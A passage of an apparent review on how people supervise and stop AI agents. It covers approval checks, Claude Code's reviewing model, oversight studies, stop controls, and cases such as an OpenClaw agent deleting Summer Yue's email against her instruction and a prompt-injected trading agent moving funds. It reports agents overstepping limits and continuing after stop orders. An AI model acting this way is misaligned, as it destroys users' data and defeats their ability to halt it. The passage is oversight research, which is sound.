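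They compared this schedule with a single check at the end, with 48 people and three kinds of task: shopping, editing images and a cooking game. The scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it went wrong late.

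This supports asking people to approve a plan, since misunderstanding the request is one of the earliest errors an agent can make. Users' willingness to reject Claude's plans also supports it. However, the study did not test plan approval, and its calculation counts only time. It also assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step. That may not be possible with a purchase or a sent email, so a schedule that minimises time could put the check too late to prevent the error. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent appears.

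### Fewer prompts and missed errors

People who tire of approval prompts find ways to avoid them. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules are broader than they look. For example, a rule that allows any Python command names only one programming language, but it permits almost anything because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

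According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company introduced its reviewing model as an alternative in a March 2026 preview. The model became the default on several plans in August. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to win approval. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

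The model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown its testers. In an earlier evaluation, it blocked 83% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous. People who reviewed as the testers did would answer 1,000 prompts and stop one or two of the ten. The model would stop eight or nine and wrongly block about four harmless actions. The model clearly does better, even allowing for the figures coming from the company that sells it, but the comparison is with inattentive people. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

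The model's mistakes follow a pattern that designers can plan for. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Operator's egg purchase involved the same mistake of treating a request as permission for everything that might follow from it.

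Who decides on an action after a model flags it also matters. In Yan's experiment, the model referred every overreach to the user, and users approved 46%. Claude Code's reviewer blocks the action first, and the agent often finds another way without asking the user, so a distracted user has fewer chances to approve something dangerous. But a user who wanted the action may have to ask for it again.

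Removing prompts for reading files is reasonable only if an enforced rule limits where the agent can send what it has read. These prompts are the most tempting to remove. Reading a file cannot damage it, and 98% of Salerno and colleagues' survey respondents were more comfortable granting read-only access than other permissions. But an agent that has read something may be able to pass it on, as in the invoice case, and two of Yan's overreaches consisted only of reading bank transactions and private messages.

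## Keeping users aware of what the agent is doing

When an agent acts without asking, its user has to notice mistakes unprompted. This requires situation awareness, which is knowing what a system is doing now, what that means and what it will do next. The usual formulation, by the engineer Mica Endsley, treats these as three levels that build on one another. Someone supervising the travel-booking agent might see that it has opened a payment page, understand that the fare is non-refundable, and expect it to pay within seconds. A user who reaches only the first level sees the payment page but has no reason to press stop.

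### What happens to people who only watch

People lose track of what an agent is doing when they stop doing the work themselves. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They gave people a navigation task with varying amounts of help from a program that could recommend or make decisions, then made the program fail. People who had let the program decide understood the situation less well and took longer to make decisions after it failed. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people passively taking in information instead of working things out.

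Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, had already explained why this matters most when something goes wrong. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These include diagnosing faults and taking over in abnormal situations. But skill fades without practice, so an operator who has spent a long time monitoring may no longer have the skill to take over when a fault occurs.

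The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. People who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has no time for that. Operators can't stay up to date by watching either, because even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the process, and Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working.

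Not all of this applies to agents. A pilot has to keep the plane in the air while working out what is wrong, but a user can often pause an agent and spend ten minutes reading. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically wherever stopping is simple and cheap. The argument about skill applies better. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills. Some people already use agents for work they have never done themselves.

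### Mode errors

A user can watch a system closely and still misread what they see if they are wrong about its mode. A mode is a setting that changes what the same action does, as caps lock changes what a key types. A mode error is acting as if the system were in one mode when it is in another.

On the Airbus A320, pilots used the same knob to set a descent as an angle or as a speed, depending on the mode. In January 1992 an A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. A likely explanation is that the crew meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees but commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as fast.

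Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how airline pilots work with automation, argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that mode errors were changing. Older equipment changed mode only when someone switched it. An automated cockpit can also change mode by itself, for example on reaching a target altitude, so a pilot can make a mode error without touching anything. In an earlier simulator experiment with 20 airline pilots, Sarter and Woods had found gaps in what the pilots knew about the modes. Like Norman's calculator users, the pilots had trouble mainly in unusual situations, especially when they had little time to think.

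Agents have modes too, and Claude Code's auto mode can switch back to manual approval by itself. If a user thinks an agent is asking about each action when it is skipping checks, they will take the absence of prompts to mean that nothing risky is happening. The interface should show the current mode where the user is looking, because they may not remember what they set last week on another screen.

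### How beliefs change with use

Experience corrects some wrong beliefs, but it can also weaken correct ones. In *The Evolution of Mental Model, Trust and Acceptance of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2013), Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems found both effects with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and at a distance from the car ahead but can't handle every situation. They gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of the same system. One was correct, one left out the system's problems, and one added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove a 56-kilometre stretch of simulated motorway three times over six weeks.

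All three groups' beliefs moved towards the correct description. Trust grew steadily both in the group that had read that description and in the group that had read about imaginary problems. People who had not been told about the real problems gradually lost trust in the system and did not regain it. So people lost trust when they discovered a fault for themselves, but not when they had been warned about it.

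In the cruise control experiment, problems that people had read about but never experienced tended to drop out of their mental models. This was harmless because the problems weren't real, but it is more worrying when a fault is real and rare. A new user might read that hidden instructions on a web page can take over an agent, then run a hundred tasks without seeing this happen. If agents resemble cruise control in this respect, the user will be less aware of the risk by the time an attack occurs.

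### Warnings and attention in the 2016 Tesla crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on a Florida highway drove under the trailer of a truck that was turning across its path, killing the car's driver. The driver was using Autopilot, which steered and controlled the speed but relied on a person to watch the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board obtained the car's data from Tesla. According to its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

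The car displayed the message "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and followed it with a chime six times. It never reached the second, louder chime because the driver always touched the wheel first. The warnings therefore worked as Tesla had designed them, but a hand on the wheel didn't mean the driver was watching the road. Fortune (2017) reported that another regulator calculated the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds before the crash, yet the driver neither braked nor steered. The car gave no warning about the truck because its systems had not identified it.

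The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot. It concluded that pressure on the steering wheel is a poor measure of attention, because driving is mostly visual and people can touch the wheel without looking up.

Wrong beliefs and missing controls are hard to separate here. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways with entry and exit ramps, and that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. The investigators could not tell whether the driver did not know this or ignored it. The car's map data was enough to identify this as the wrong kind of road, but the car still let the driver turn Autopilot on. Tesla later made warnings come sooner and made Autosteer unavailable for up to an hour after three warnings. At the time of the report, drivers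 could still use Autosteer on any road with adequate lane markings.

### People who check the wrong thing

Unlike the Tesla driver, who did very little checking, people using agents may check a good deal and still miss the error. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 36 people who supervised a coding agent.

Each person had six short Python programming tasks. The agent wrote its solution straight into the file, and the person could read it, run it with their own examples, change it or question the agent. The solution had to pass a set of automatic checks before the person could submit it. Two of the agent's six solutions were correct, two had a defect that made the checks fail, and two had a silent defect, which the checks missed. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality.

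People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with available results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the compulsory checks on the code. In 23 cases the extra checking was only generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they examined a risk that came from the task's requirements, and 35 of those attempts produced evidence of the defect. In five cases the person had the evidence in front of them and didn't recognise it.

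One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a person has to ask what could be wrong with this particular program.

The researchers also looked for signs that could tell a computer when someone was overseeing properly. Smart glasses tracked people's gaze, a watch recorded heart and breathing measurements, and the software logged typing and mouse movements:

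- **Gaze** was unreliable. People who caught a defect shifted their eyes less often on average, but this pattern did not hold up among the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other.
- The watch's measurements did not differ between defects that people fixed and defects they missed. Signs of arousal mostly declined as the session went on.
- Pauses were more informative. People spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed a defect, against 43% when they missed one.
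- People also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, although some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the defect after they had found it.

Some carmakers now use cameras that track the driver's eyes or head, which makes sense because much of driving is watching the road. The gaze results suggest that a similar camera would be less useful for someone checking an agent's code, since they can look at the faulty line without noticing the fault.

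People with more skill in the underlying work fixed more of the silent defects, as Bainbridge would have expected. Beginners in Python fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. People fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. They didn't check more often in the second half, but their checks were better targeted. The feedback may have helped, though practice could also explain some of the improvement.

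A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. The overall success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since it ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

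### How developers oversee agents at work

Professionals also rely on passing tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: they set limits and wrote standing instructions before giving the agent a task, planned the work with it, watched it run, and reviewed the result.

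The developers rarely monitored agents live. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who did only glanced at it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that was taking unusually long. Two said that correcting an agent partway through was inefficient and unreliable, and one of them preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers could skip live monitoring because they had split the work into small tasks that finished quickly. That explanation applies less as agents take on jobs that last for hours.

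Developers much more often reviewed the agent's work afterward, and they used four shortcuts to do so. They treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the output, believing that problems would stand out. They also trusted the agent when the subject was new to them. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

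Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. That is fair for a throwaway prototype, but passing tests are what misled people about the silent defects. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is worse, because people then check least where they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer, however, insisted on reading and approving every line of serious software.

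### Comparing displays

An interface can show an agent's work in at least five ways, which products often combine.

| Display | What it is good for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | Finding out afterwards what happened | It is too long to follow while the agent works |
| Summary | Seeing the current state at a glance | A model usually writes it and may leave out or misreport something |
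| Plan | Catching a misunderstanding before work starts | The agent may depart from it |
| Live view | Seeing the actions themselves | The user has to keep watching |
| Alert | Calling back a user who is doing something else | It depends on software recognising the problem |

Logs and live views suit people who have time to watch, and few do. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent to catch errors, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But they mostly felt that watching wasted their time, and they found the agent's running account of its reasoning hard to follow. One kept missing when the agent finished, despite watching for it.

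*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied people overseeing an agent while busy with another task. Thirty people did arithmetic while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet in a background window. The researchers had told the agent to put two random errors into each column of 16 scores. Participants gained 3 points for each correct score and lost 12 for each wrong one, which gave them a reason to check.

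The researchers compared three displays. The first was an ordinary chat log. The second added a small window, always visible, with a one-sentence summary of what the agent was doing. The third was their own system, Sidekick, which added a screenshot and a colour to that window. A separate AI model compared the screen before and after each action to judge whether the action had worked. The window turned from green to yellow after more than three failed actions in a row, to orange after more than six, and to red after more than eight, when Sidekick also paused the agent. When the user came back to the spreadsheet, Sidekick replayed what the agent had done, with spoken commentary.

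| Average per eight-minute session | Chat log | Text summary | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the spreadsheet | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Spreadsheet score | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Total score, including arithmetic | 148.3 | 138.9 | 162.6 |
| Switches between tasks | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds on the spreadsheet per visit | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

Sidekick cut the errors by about half, and people did not check the agent significantly more often or for longer. Its total score was also higher than the chat log's, but that difference could be due to chance. The text summary did no better than the chat log. Some people found the summary impossible to read while calculating, and one said its unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine".

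Twenty-one participants praised the coloured alerts, but the replay may have accounted for much of Sidekick's effect. The agent made its deliberate errors two at a time, and the colour changed only after a longer run of failures. Chang and colleagues tested all of Sidekick's features together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed.

Pu and colleagues tried to make waiting more useful with a side panel called Sidecar. It reads the agent's work in progress and lists choices the agent has made without being told to, such as the formula for how many dishes a party needs. It also suggests ideas to explore and answers questions, but it can't change the agent's work. Sixteen people at a large technology company made short videos or small web applications with and without it.

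People typically waited a little over a minute for the agent. They spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs without the Sidecar panel and 13% with it. With Sidecar, they felt less scattered and more involved in what the agent was doing, and six discovered an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. But they rated the mental demand at 5 out of 7, compared with 2.5 without the panel, and many paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent's code. Sidecar kept people's attention closer to the work, but the study did not count how many of the agent's errors they caught, so it does not show that they supervised the agent better. Several also mentioned Sidecar's novelty, which may wear off.

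Sidecar's list of choices helps users notice when an agent has misread a vague request. Sidekick's colours don't reveal this mistake, because the window stays green if the agent carries out every action successfully. The user can catch it only by seeing how the agent interpreted the request.

### Do agents push people out of oversight?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem extends beyond displays, because supervising agents wears away the attention, judgement and skill that supervision needs. They say today's products make this worse. Among other remedies, they want developers to build in friction, such as having users record their own view before they see the agent's. They also want employers to provide breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI.

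There is good evidence that attention falls within a single session. Endsley and Kiris found that people lost awareness after working with automation for a short time, and approval fatigue looks like a similar effect.

Evidence of lasting damage is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay is different from supervising an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how well someone catches errors. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on the developer interview study that Passi co-wrote. That study describes shortcuts at one point in time, so it can't show that anyone's oversight had got worse. In *Looks Fine to Me*, frequent users of agents were no worse at catching silent defects than occasional users. This is slight evidence against a lasting decline, although a study of 36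 people could easily miss one.

Mitchell and colleagues warn of a potential feedback loop, though they have no measurements of it happening. Tired users approve work that they haven't examined. If developers then train models on those approvals, the models may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that people approve even more readily, weakening oversight with each round. Each step is plausible, but the loop depends on developers treating an approval as proof of good work. Anthropic, at least, has reason not to do so, because its own test with dangerous commands showed that approvals can be unreliable.

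A more hopeful view is that selective alerts are enough. Users don't need to watch an agent all day if software can monitor it and alert them when something looks wrong. Bainbridge's half-hour limit supports this view, and Sidekick shows that people can catch more errors without spending longer checking. The software can also pause the agent when it sends an alert, which gives the user more time than a pilot usually has to work out what is happening.

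Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are part of the solution, but argue that no interface can make up for exhaustion or for a user who doesn't understand the work. The results for beginners in Python support the second point. An alert with the text "check the refunds" would have helped some of those beginners, but software that could detect the problem with the refunds could probably have fixed it too.

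How far users can rely on alerts depends mainly on whether the detector misses the same things as the agent. The Tesla's collision warning failed along with Autopilot because neither identified the truck. Alerts work best for problems that software can recognise independently, such as an agent that is stuck, a payment above a set limit or an attempt to open a forbidden folder. They work much less well when the agent has misunderstood what the user wanted, because a second model may misunderstand it in the same way. In those cases, someone who knows the subject has to check the agent's choices, at least when the result matters.

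Somebody also has to check that the alerts still work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them, and giving the user a break or more training if not. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Planting only a few errors should do less harm, and including some that should set off an alert will also test whether the alerts work.

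## Stopping an agent or taking over from it

A user who notices a mistake still needs a control that works on the part of the system making it. As the travel-booking example showed, different ways of "stopping" an agent leave different parts of it running.

### What each intervention acts on

In the table, "run" means one stretch of work on a request, and "subordinate agent" means an agent that the main agent starts to do part of the job.

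| Intervention | What it acts on | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the agent to stop | The language model, which has to read the message and comply | Everything, until the model reads the message, and possibly afterwards |
| Pausing | The current run, which keeps its place | Scheduled jobs and subordinate agents, and the run itself once someone resumes it |
| Cancelling the task | The current run and, in some products, the actions queued behind it | Scheduled jobs, background programs and sometimes subordinate agents |
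| Taking the controls | The mouse, keyboard or browser tab | Anything the agent does elsewhere, such as through a direct connection to an email account |
| Revoking access | One account, folder or connection | All work that doesn't need it, and any copies the agent has already made |
| Terminating the process | The running program on one computer | Parts of the agent on other computers, programs it started separately, and whatever resumes when the program restarts |

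Neither stopping an agent nor taking over from it can recall a request that another company's server has already carried out. Queued actions are easier to stop, but only if the user knows about them. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who tricked a cryptocurrency trading agent into moving funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until about $106,200 had left the wallet.

Similar-looking stop controls can have different effects in OpenClaw, the self-hosted agent that takes orders through a chat app. According to the documentation page *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, typing /stop in the chat ends that session's work, clears its queue and cancels its active subordinate agents. Other programs can also send OpenClaw a stop request, but one that names no particular run leaves the subordinate agents working. Commands that the agent deliberately started in the background also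 keep running. To end one of those, OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* advises users to ask the agent to kill it, so they again depend on the model's cooperation.

The user has to stop scheduled jobs separately, by deleting them or turning the scheduler off. OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)* explains that the gateway, the part that receives messages, also runs these jobs and keeps them on disk so that a restart doesn't lose them.

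Terminating the process means ending the running program through the operating system rather than asking the agent to stop. In OpenClaw, this can be less final than /stop, although it sounds like the most final option. When the program starts again, it resumes subordinate agents that the shutdown interrupted, even after a forced kill, provided it can confirm that the person who started them still has the authority. It doesn't resume those that a user explicitly stopped. Someone who kills the program to stop its work could therefore set some of that work going again by restarting the program later. Similarly, Cloudflare's toolkit for building agents has a command that forcibly stops a subordinate agent, but Cloudflare's *Sub agents* notes that the agent will restart the next time the main agent calls it.

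Users also mix up controls with similar names. All Things How, a how-to site, warns that /stop in the chat ends the agent's current session, whereas "openclaw gateway stop", typed at the computer, ends the gateway's process.

Stopping an agent can do damage by leaving a job half done. An agent that is moving files by copying them and then deleting the originals will leave duplicates if someone stops it between the two steps, which is untidy but harmless. If it is replacing a customer database, stopping halfway might leave the business with neither the old version nor the new one. Pausing suits a user who isn't yet sure anything is wrong, because it gives them time to check without abandoning the work.

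### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, could not stop an OpenClaw agent that was deleting her email. Fortune (2026) reported that her post about it drew nearly 10 million views. Almost everything known about the incident comes from Yue's posts and screenshots, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents it as her report.

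Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sent it messages from her phone. For weeks it had sorted a "toy inbox" without trouble. Then she asked it to check her real inbox too and, as Willison quotes her, to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to".

The agent started deleting messages without asking. Yue's screenshot shows its commands, which were meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini. She later wrote to the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes that message.

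It is unclear how many emails Meta's safety director lost. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported hundreds, while IBTimes UK reported thousands.

### Why it started and why it didn't stop

Yue thought the agent had lost her instruction during compaction. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Yue believed that her inbox was large enough to trigger this and that the summary had left out the order to wait. This is plausible because her instruction was only in the chat, and Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that OpenClaw has a separate memory file whose contents survive compaction. But Yue was not sure this was the whole cause. When someone suggested that other instructions had made the agent too eager, she replied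 that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, might have missed one, and had not worked that part out.

The agent may have started deleting because it lost the instruction, but that can't explain why her messages from 6:01 onwards failed, because those were new orders.

PC Gamer reported that people replying to Yue on X said the single word "stop" would have worked. OpenClaw's code supports this. The code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows the old rule and the new one. Under the old rule, a message ended the run without involving the model if it consisted entirely of one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. The program recognised /stop separately. Capital letters made no difference, but extra words did, so neither "STOP OPENCLAW" nor Yue's other messages counted as stop commands.

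OpenClaw treated anything else as an ordinary message, and a setting determined when the model received it. According to OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's January documentation kept by an offshoot of the project, the default at that time was to hold new messages until the current run ended and then give them to the model together. If Yue was using the default, the model may not have received any of her messages while it was deleting her email. Under another setting, the program would have passed them to the model between actions, and the model would have continued deleting despite receiving them.

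The screenshots don't show which of these happened, and neither Yue's setting nor her version of OpenClaw is known. News reports that the agent ignored her may therefore be wrong. If her messages were queued, a better-behaved model would not have helped.

### Whether she needed better knowledge or a better control

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success with the toy inbox had made her overconfident. She was hardly a novice, though, and a deeper understanding of language models would probably not have saved her email. She needed only to know that the program around the model recognised a few exact words and treated every other message as conversation. With that knowledge, she could probably have stopped the agent from her phone at 6:01. Kieras and Bovair found this kind of knowledge useful because people can work out from it what to do.

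Even so, the control was poor, because alarmed people tend to say more, and on OpenClaw a more emphatic message was less likely to work. PC Gamer's writer thought it strange that Yue had not tried "stop" by itself, but designers of emergency controls should expect users to be frightened, to be in a hurry and to have forgotten the manual.

OpenClaw's developers changed the control within days. The release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) list additions including "stop openclaw", "do not do that", stop words in other languages, and tolerance for exclamation marks. With these changes, all three of Yue's orders would have ended the run.

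The new list still covers only specific phrases. The current documentation doesn't include "Stop deleting my emails", or "wait", which was one of the original six. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the program now passes other messages to the model during the run by default, after any command already under way has finished. A user who types "Stop deleting my emails" therefore can't interrupt the current command, and must rely on the model to follow the instruction afterwards.

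Whole messages are matched this strictly because someone might type "stop at the second hotel" to a travel agent without wanting to end the booking. OpenClaw has an "interrupt" setting under which any new message ends the run, but the user then can't correct the agent without stopping it. Anthropic's Claude Tag, which people address by writing @Claude in a thread, uses special commands instead. Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands* describes a few exact words, each beginning with an exclamation mark, that trigger fixed actions such as restarting a stuck session. People are unlikely to type these by accident, although someone who doesn't know them is also unlikely to guess one in an emergency.

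A visible stop button avoids both problems. OpenClaw had one in its web interface, but Yue was looking at a chat app. The better remedy here was therefore to put a stop button where the user gives orders. That would only have limited the loss, and to prevent it Yue would have needed an enforced rule, such as a connection that let the agent read her email but not delete any.

### Interrupting and disabling: the Boeing 737 MAX

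An intervention can work at first and then stop working. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how dangerous this is when the people in charge don't know it will happen.

The aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS, which could lower the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. It acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, and it relied on one sensor at a time. Pilots had two main ways to stop it. They could use a pair of thumb switches on each control wheel, which they used constantly to trim the aircraft, meaning to adjust the stabiliser so that they didn't have to keep pushing or pulling on the wheel. This interrupted MCAS, but if the sensor reading was still high, MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot let go. Pilots could also disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with a pair of cutout switches on the central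 console, which disabled MCAS until somebody switched the motor back on.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 triggered the MCAS software more than 20 times after take-off from Jakarta, according to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee. For most of the flight, the captain interrupted MCAS and reversed its effect with the thumb switches, but neither pilot disabled it. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died.

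A different crew had flown the same aircraft the night before with the same fault. That captain turned the stabiliser motor off with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and turned it off again for the rest of the flight. They landed safely. These pilots did not know about MCAS either, but they managed because they found the control that stopped it from moving the stabiliser. The captain's written report of the fault did not mention using the switches, and the next crew had no warning from it.

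The Indonesian investigators found that the flight manuals did not describe MCAS, and they listed the lack of guidance among the factors that contributed to the crash. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that the Federal Aviation Administration had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Pilots had a procedure for a stabiliser that moved on its own, and it included the cutout switches. Boeing assumed they would recognise an MCAS fault as a case of this. The NTSB criticised that assumption in September 2019 because Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond when the same sensor failure also set off several other warnings. The symptoms were also misleading, because a runaway stabiliser normally keeps moving, whereas this one stopped when the pilot corrected it and then started again. Pulling back on the control column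 would have stopped the movement on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told airlines in a bulletin that the movement could restart five seconds after a pilot released the thumb switches, and the FAA ordered airlines to put the cutout procedure in their manuals. The bulletin did not name MCAS, but Boeing named it in a message to airlines a few days later.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had better information, but their aircraft still crashed on 10 March 2019. They used the cutout switches about two minutes after take-off, according to the preliminary report of Ethiopia's accident investigators. This disconnected the motor, so they had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. The first officer tried and said it wasn't working. The aircraft was flying very fast, which greatly increases the force needed to turn the wheel. About two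 and a half minutes after the cutout, the flight recorder picked up two brief inputs from the thumb switches, which would have moved the stabiliser only if the crew had reconnected the motor. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

Lack of information was therefore the larger problem in the first crash. In the second, the crew knew which switches to use, but using them also disabled the motor they needed to recover.

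Likewise, pausing an agent's run or taking the mouse interrupts the agent, but a scheduled job can start it again the next morning. When someone presses stop, the interface should show whether anything will start again and when. For the travel-booking agent described earlier, the message could be "Booking stopped. The fare check will still run at 7:00 tomorrow," with a button to cancel the check. Designers should also make sure disabling the agent doesn't lock the user out. If a company has reached its customers' records only through an agent's account, revoking that account stops the agent but may leave nobody able to repair the records.

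### When people step in

Most interventions are much less dramatic. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using CowPilot, an open-source browser agent. Each person did ten tasks that were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten they chose themselves. They could pause the agent, take some steps themselves and hand control back.

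On the shared tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6. On the tasks people chose, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. These averages imply about 500 human steps, but the study gives a total of 1,476, so it is unclear how much people intervened.

People stepped in when the agent made a mistake or got stuck in a loop, such as when it chose a location filter before it had finished searching for a product. They also helped with things it handled badly, such as drop-down menus and tests meant to keep bots out. A few took over before anything had gone wrong, because the agent had failed at the task before and they feared a mistake they could not undo.

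Other interventions had more to do with the user's own request. For example, someone who asked for toothpaste might not realise that the brand mattered to them until they saw the agent pick the wrong one.

Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups:

| Pattern | How often they intervened | When | Whether they handed control back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely, if at all | No clear pattern | Seldom relevant |
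| Takeover | Seldom | Late in the task | Seldom, as they often finished it themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | Some of the time |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Nearly always |

The researchers chose to have the sorting program make four groups. With only 20 people, or five per group on average, another sample might divide differently. The groups still illustrate that people want different things from a takeover. Someone who plans to finish the job needs the agent to stop cleanly and leave the page usable, while someone who fixes one field and hands control back needs the agent to detect the change, or it may undo it.

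The patterns describe what people did but not how well they supervised. A hands-off user may have been satisfied with the agent or may have missed its mistakes, and the study did not count the mistakes people let through.

Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict, at each step, whether the user was about to intervene. The best model was right 85.3% of the time, but always predicting "no" would have been equally accurate because users intervened at only about one step in seven. On a measure of how well it found interventions without raising false alarms, the model scored 0.30 out of 1. The study's headline improvement of more than 60% is relative to the models' untrained versions, which did far worse than always predicting "no".

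The researchers then built these predictions into an agent that asked for the user's input only when it expected an intervention. Sixteen people, four of them from the first study, gave it ratings that averaged 36.8% higher than the original agent's. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two versions and measured opinions rather than errors caught. An agent could reasonably use such predictions to choose when to ask a question, but they are much too weak to justify ever removing the stop button, which should always be available.

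### How quickly a stop has to work

The damage an agent does before it stops can be estimated with a simple formula:

harm = *r* × (*t*ₙ + *t*ᵈ + *t*ʳ + *t*ˢ)

Here *r* is the rate at which the agent does harm. The four times are how long the user takes to notice the problem, to decide to act and to reach a control, and how long the control takes to work. Suppose an agent is wrongly deleting two emails a second. The times below are invented but plausible.

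| Situation | Noticing | Deciding | Reaching | Stopping | Emails deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
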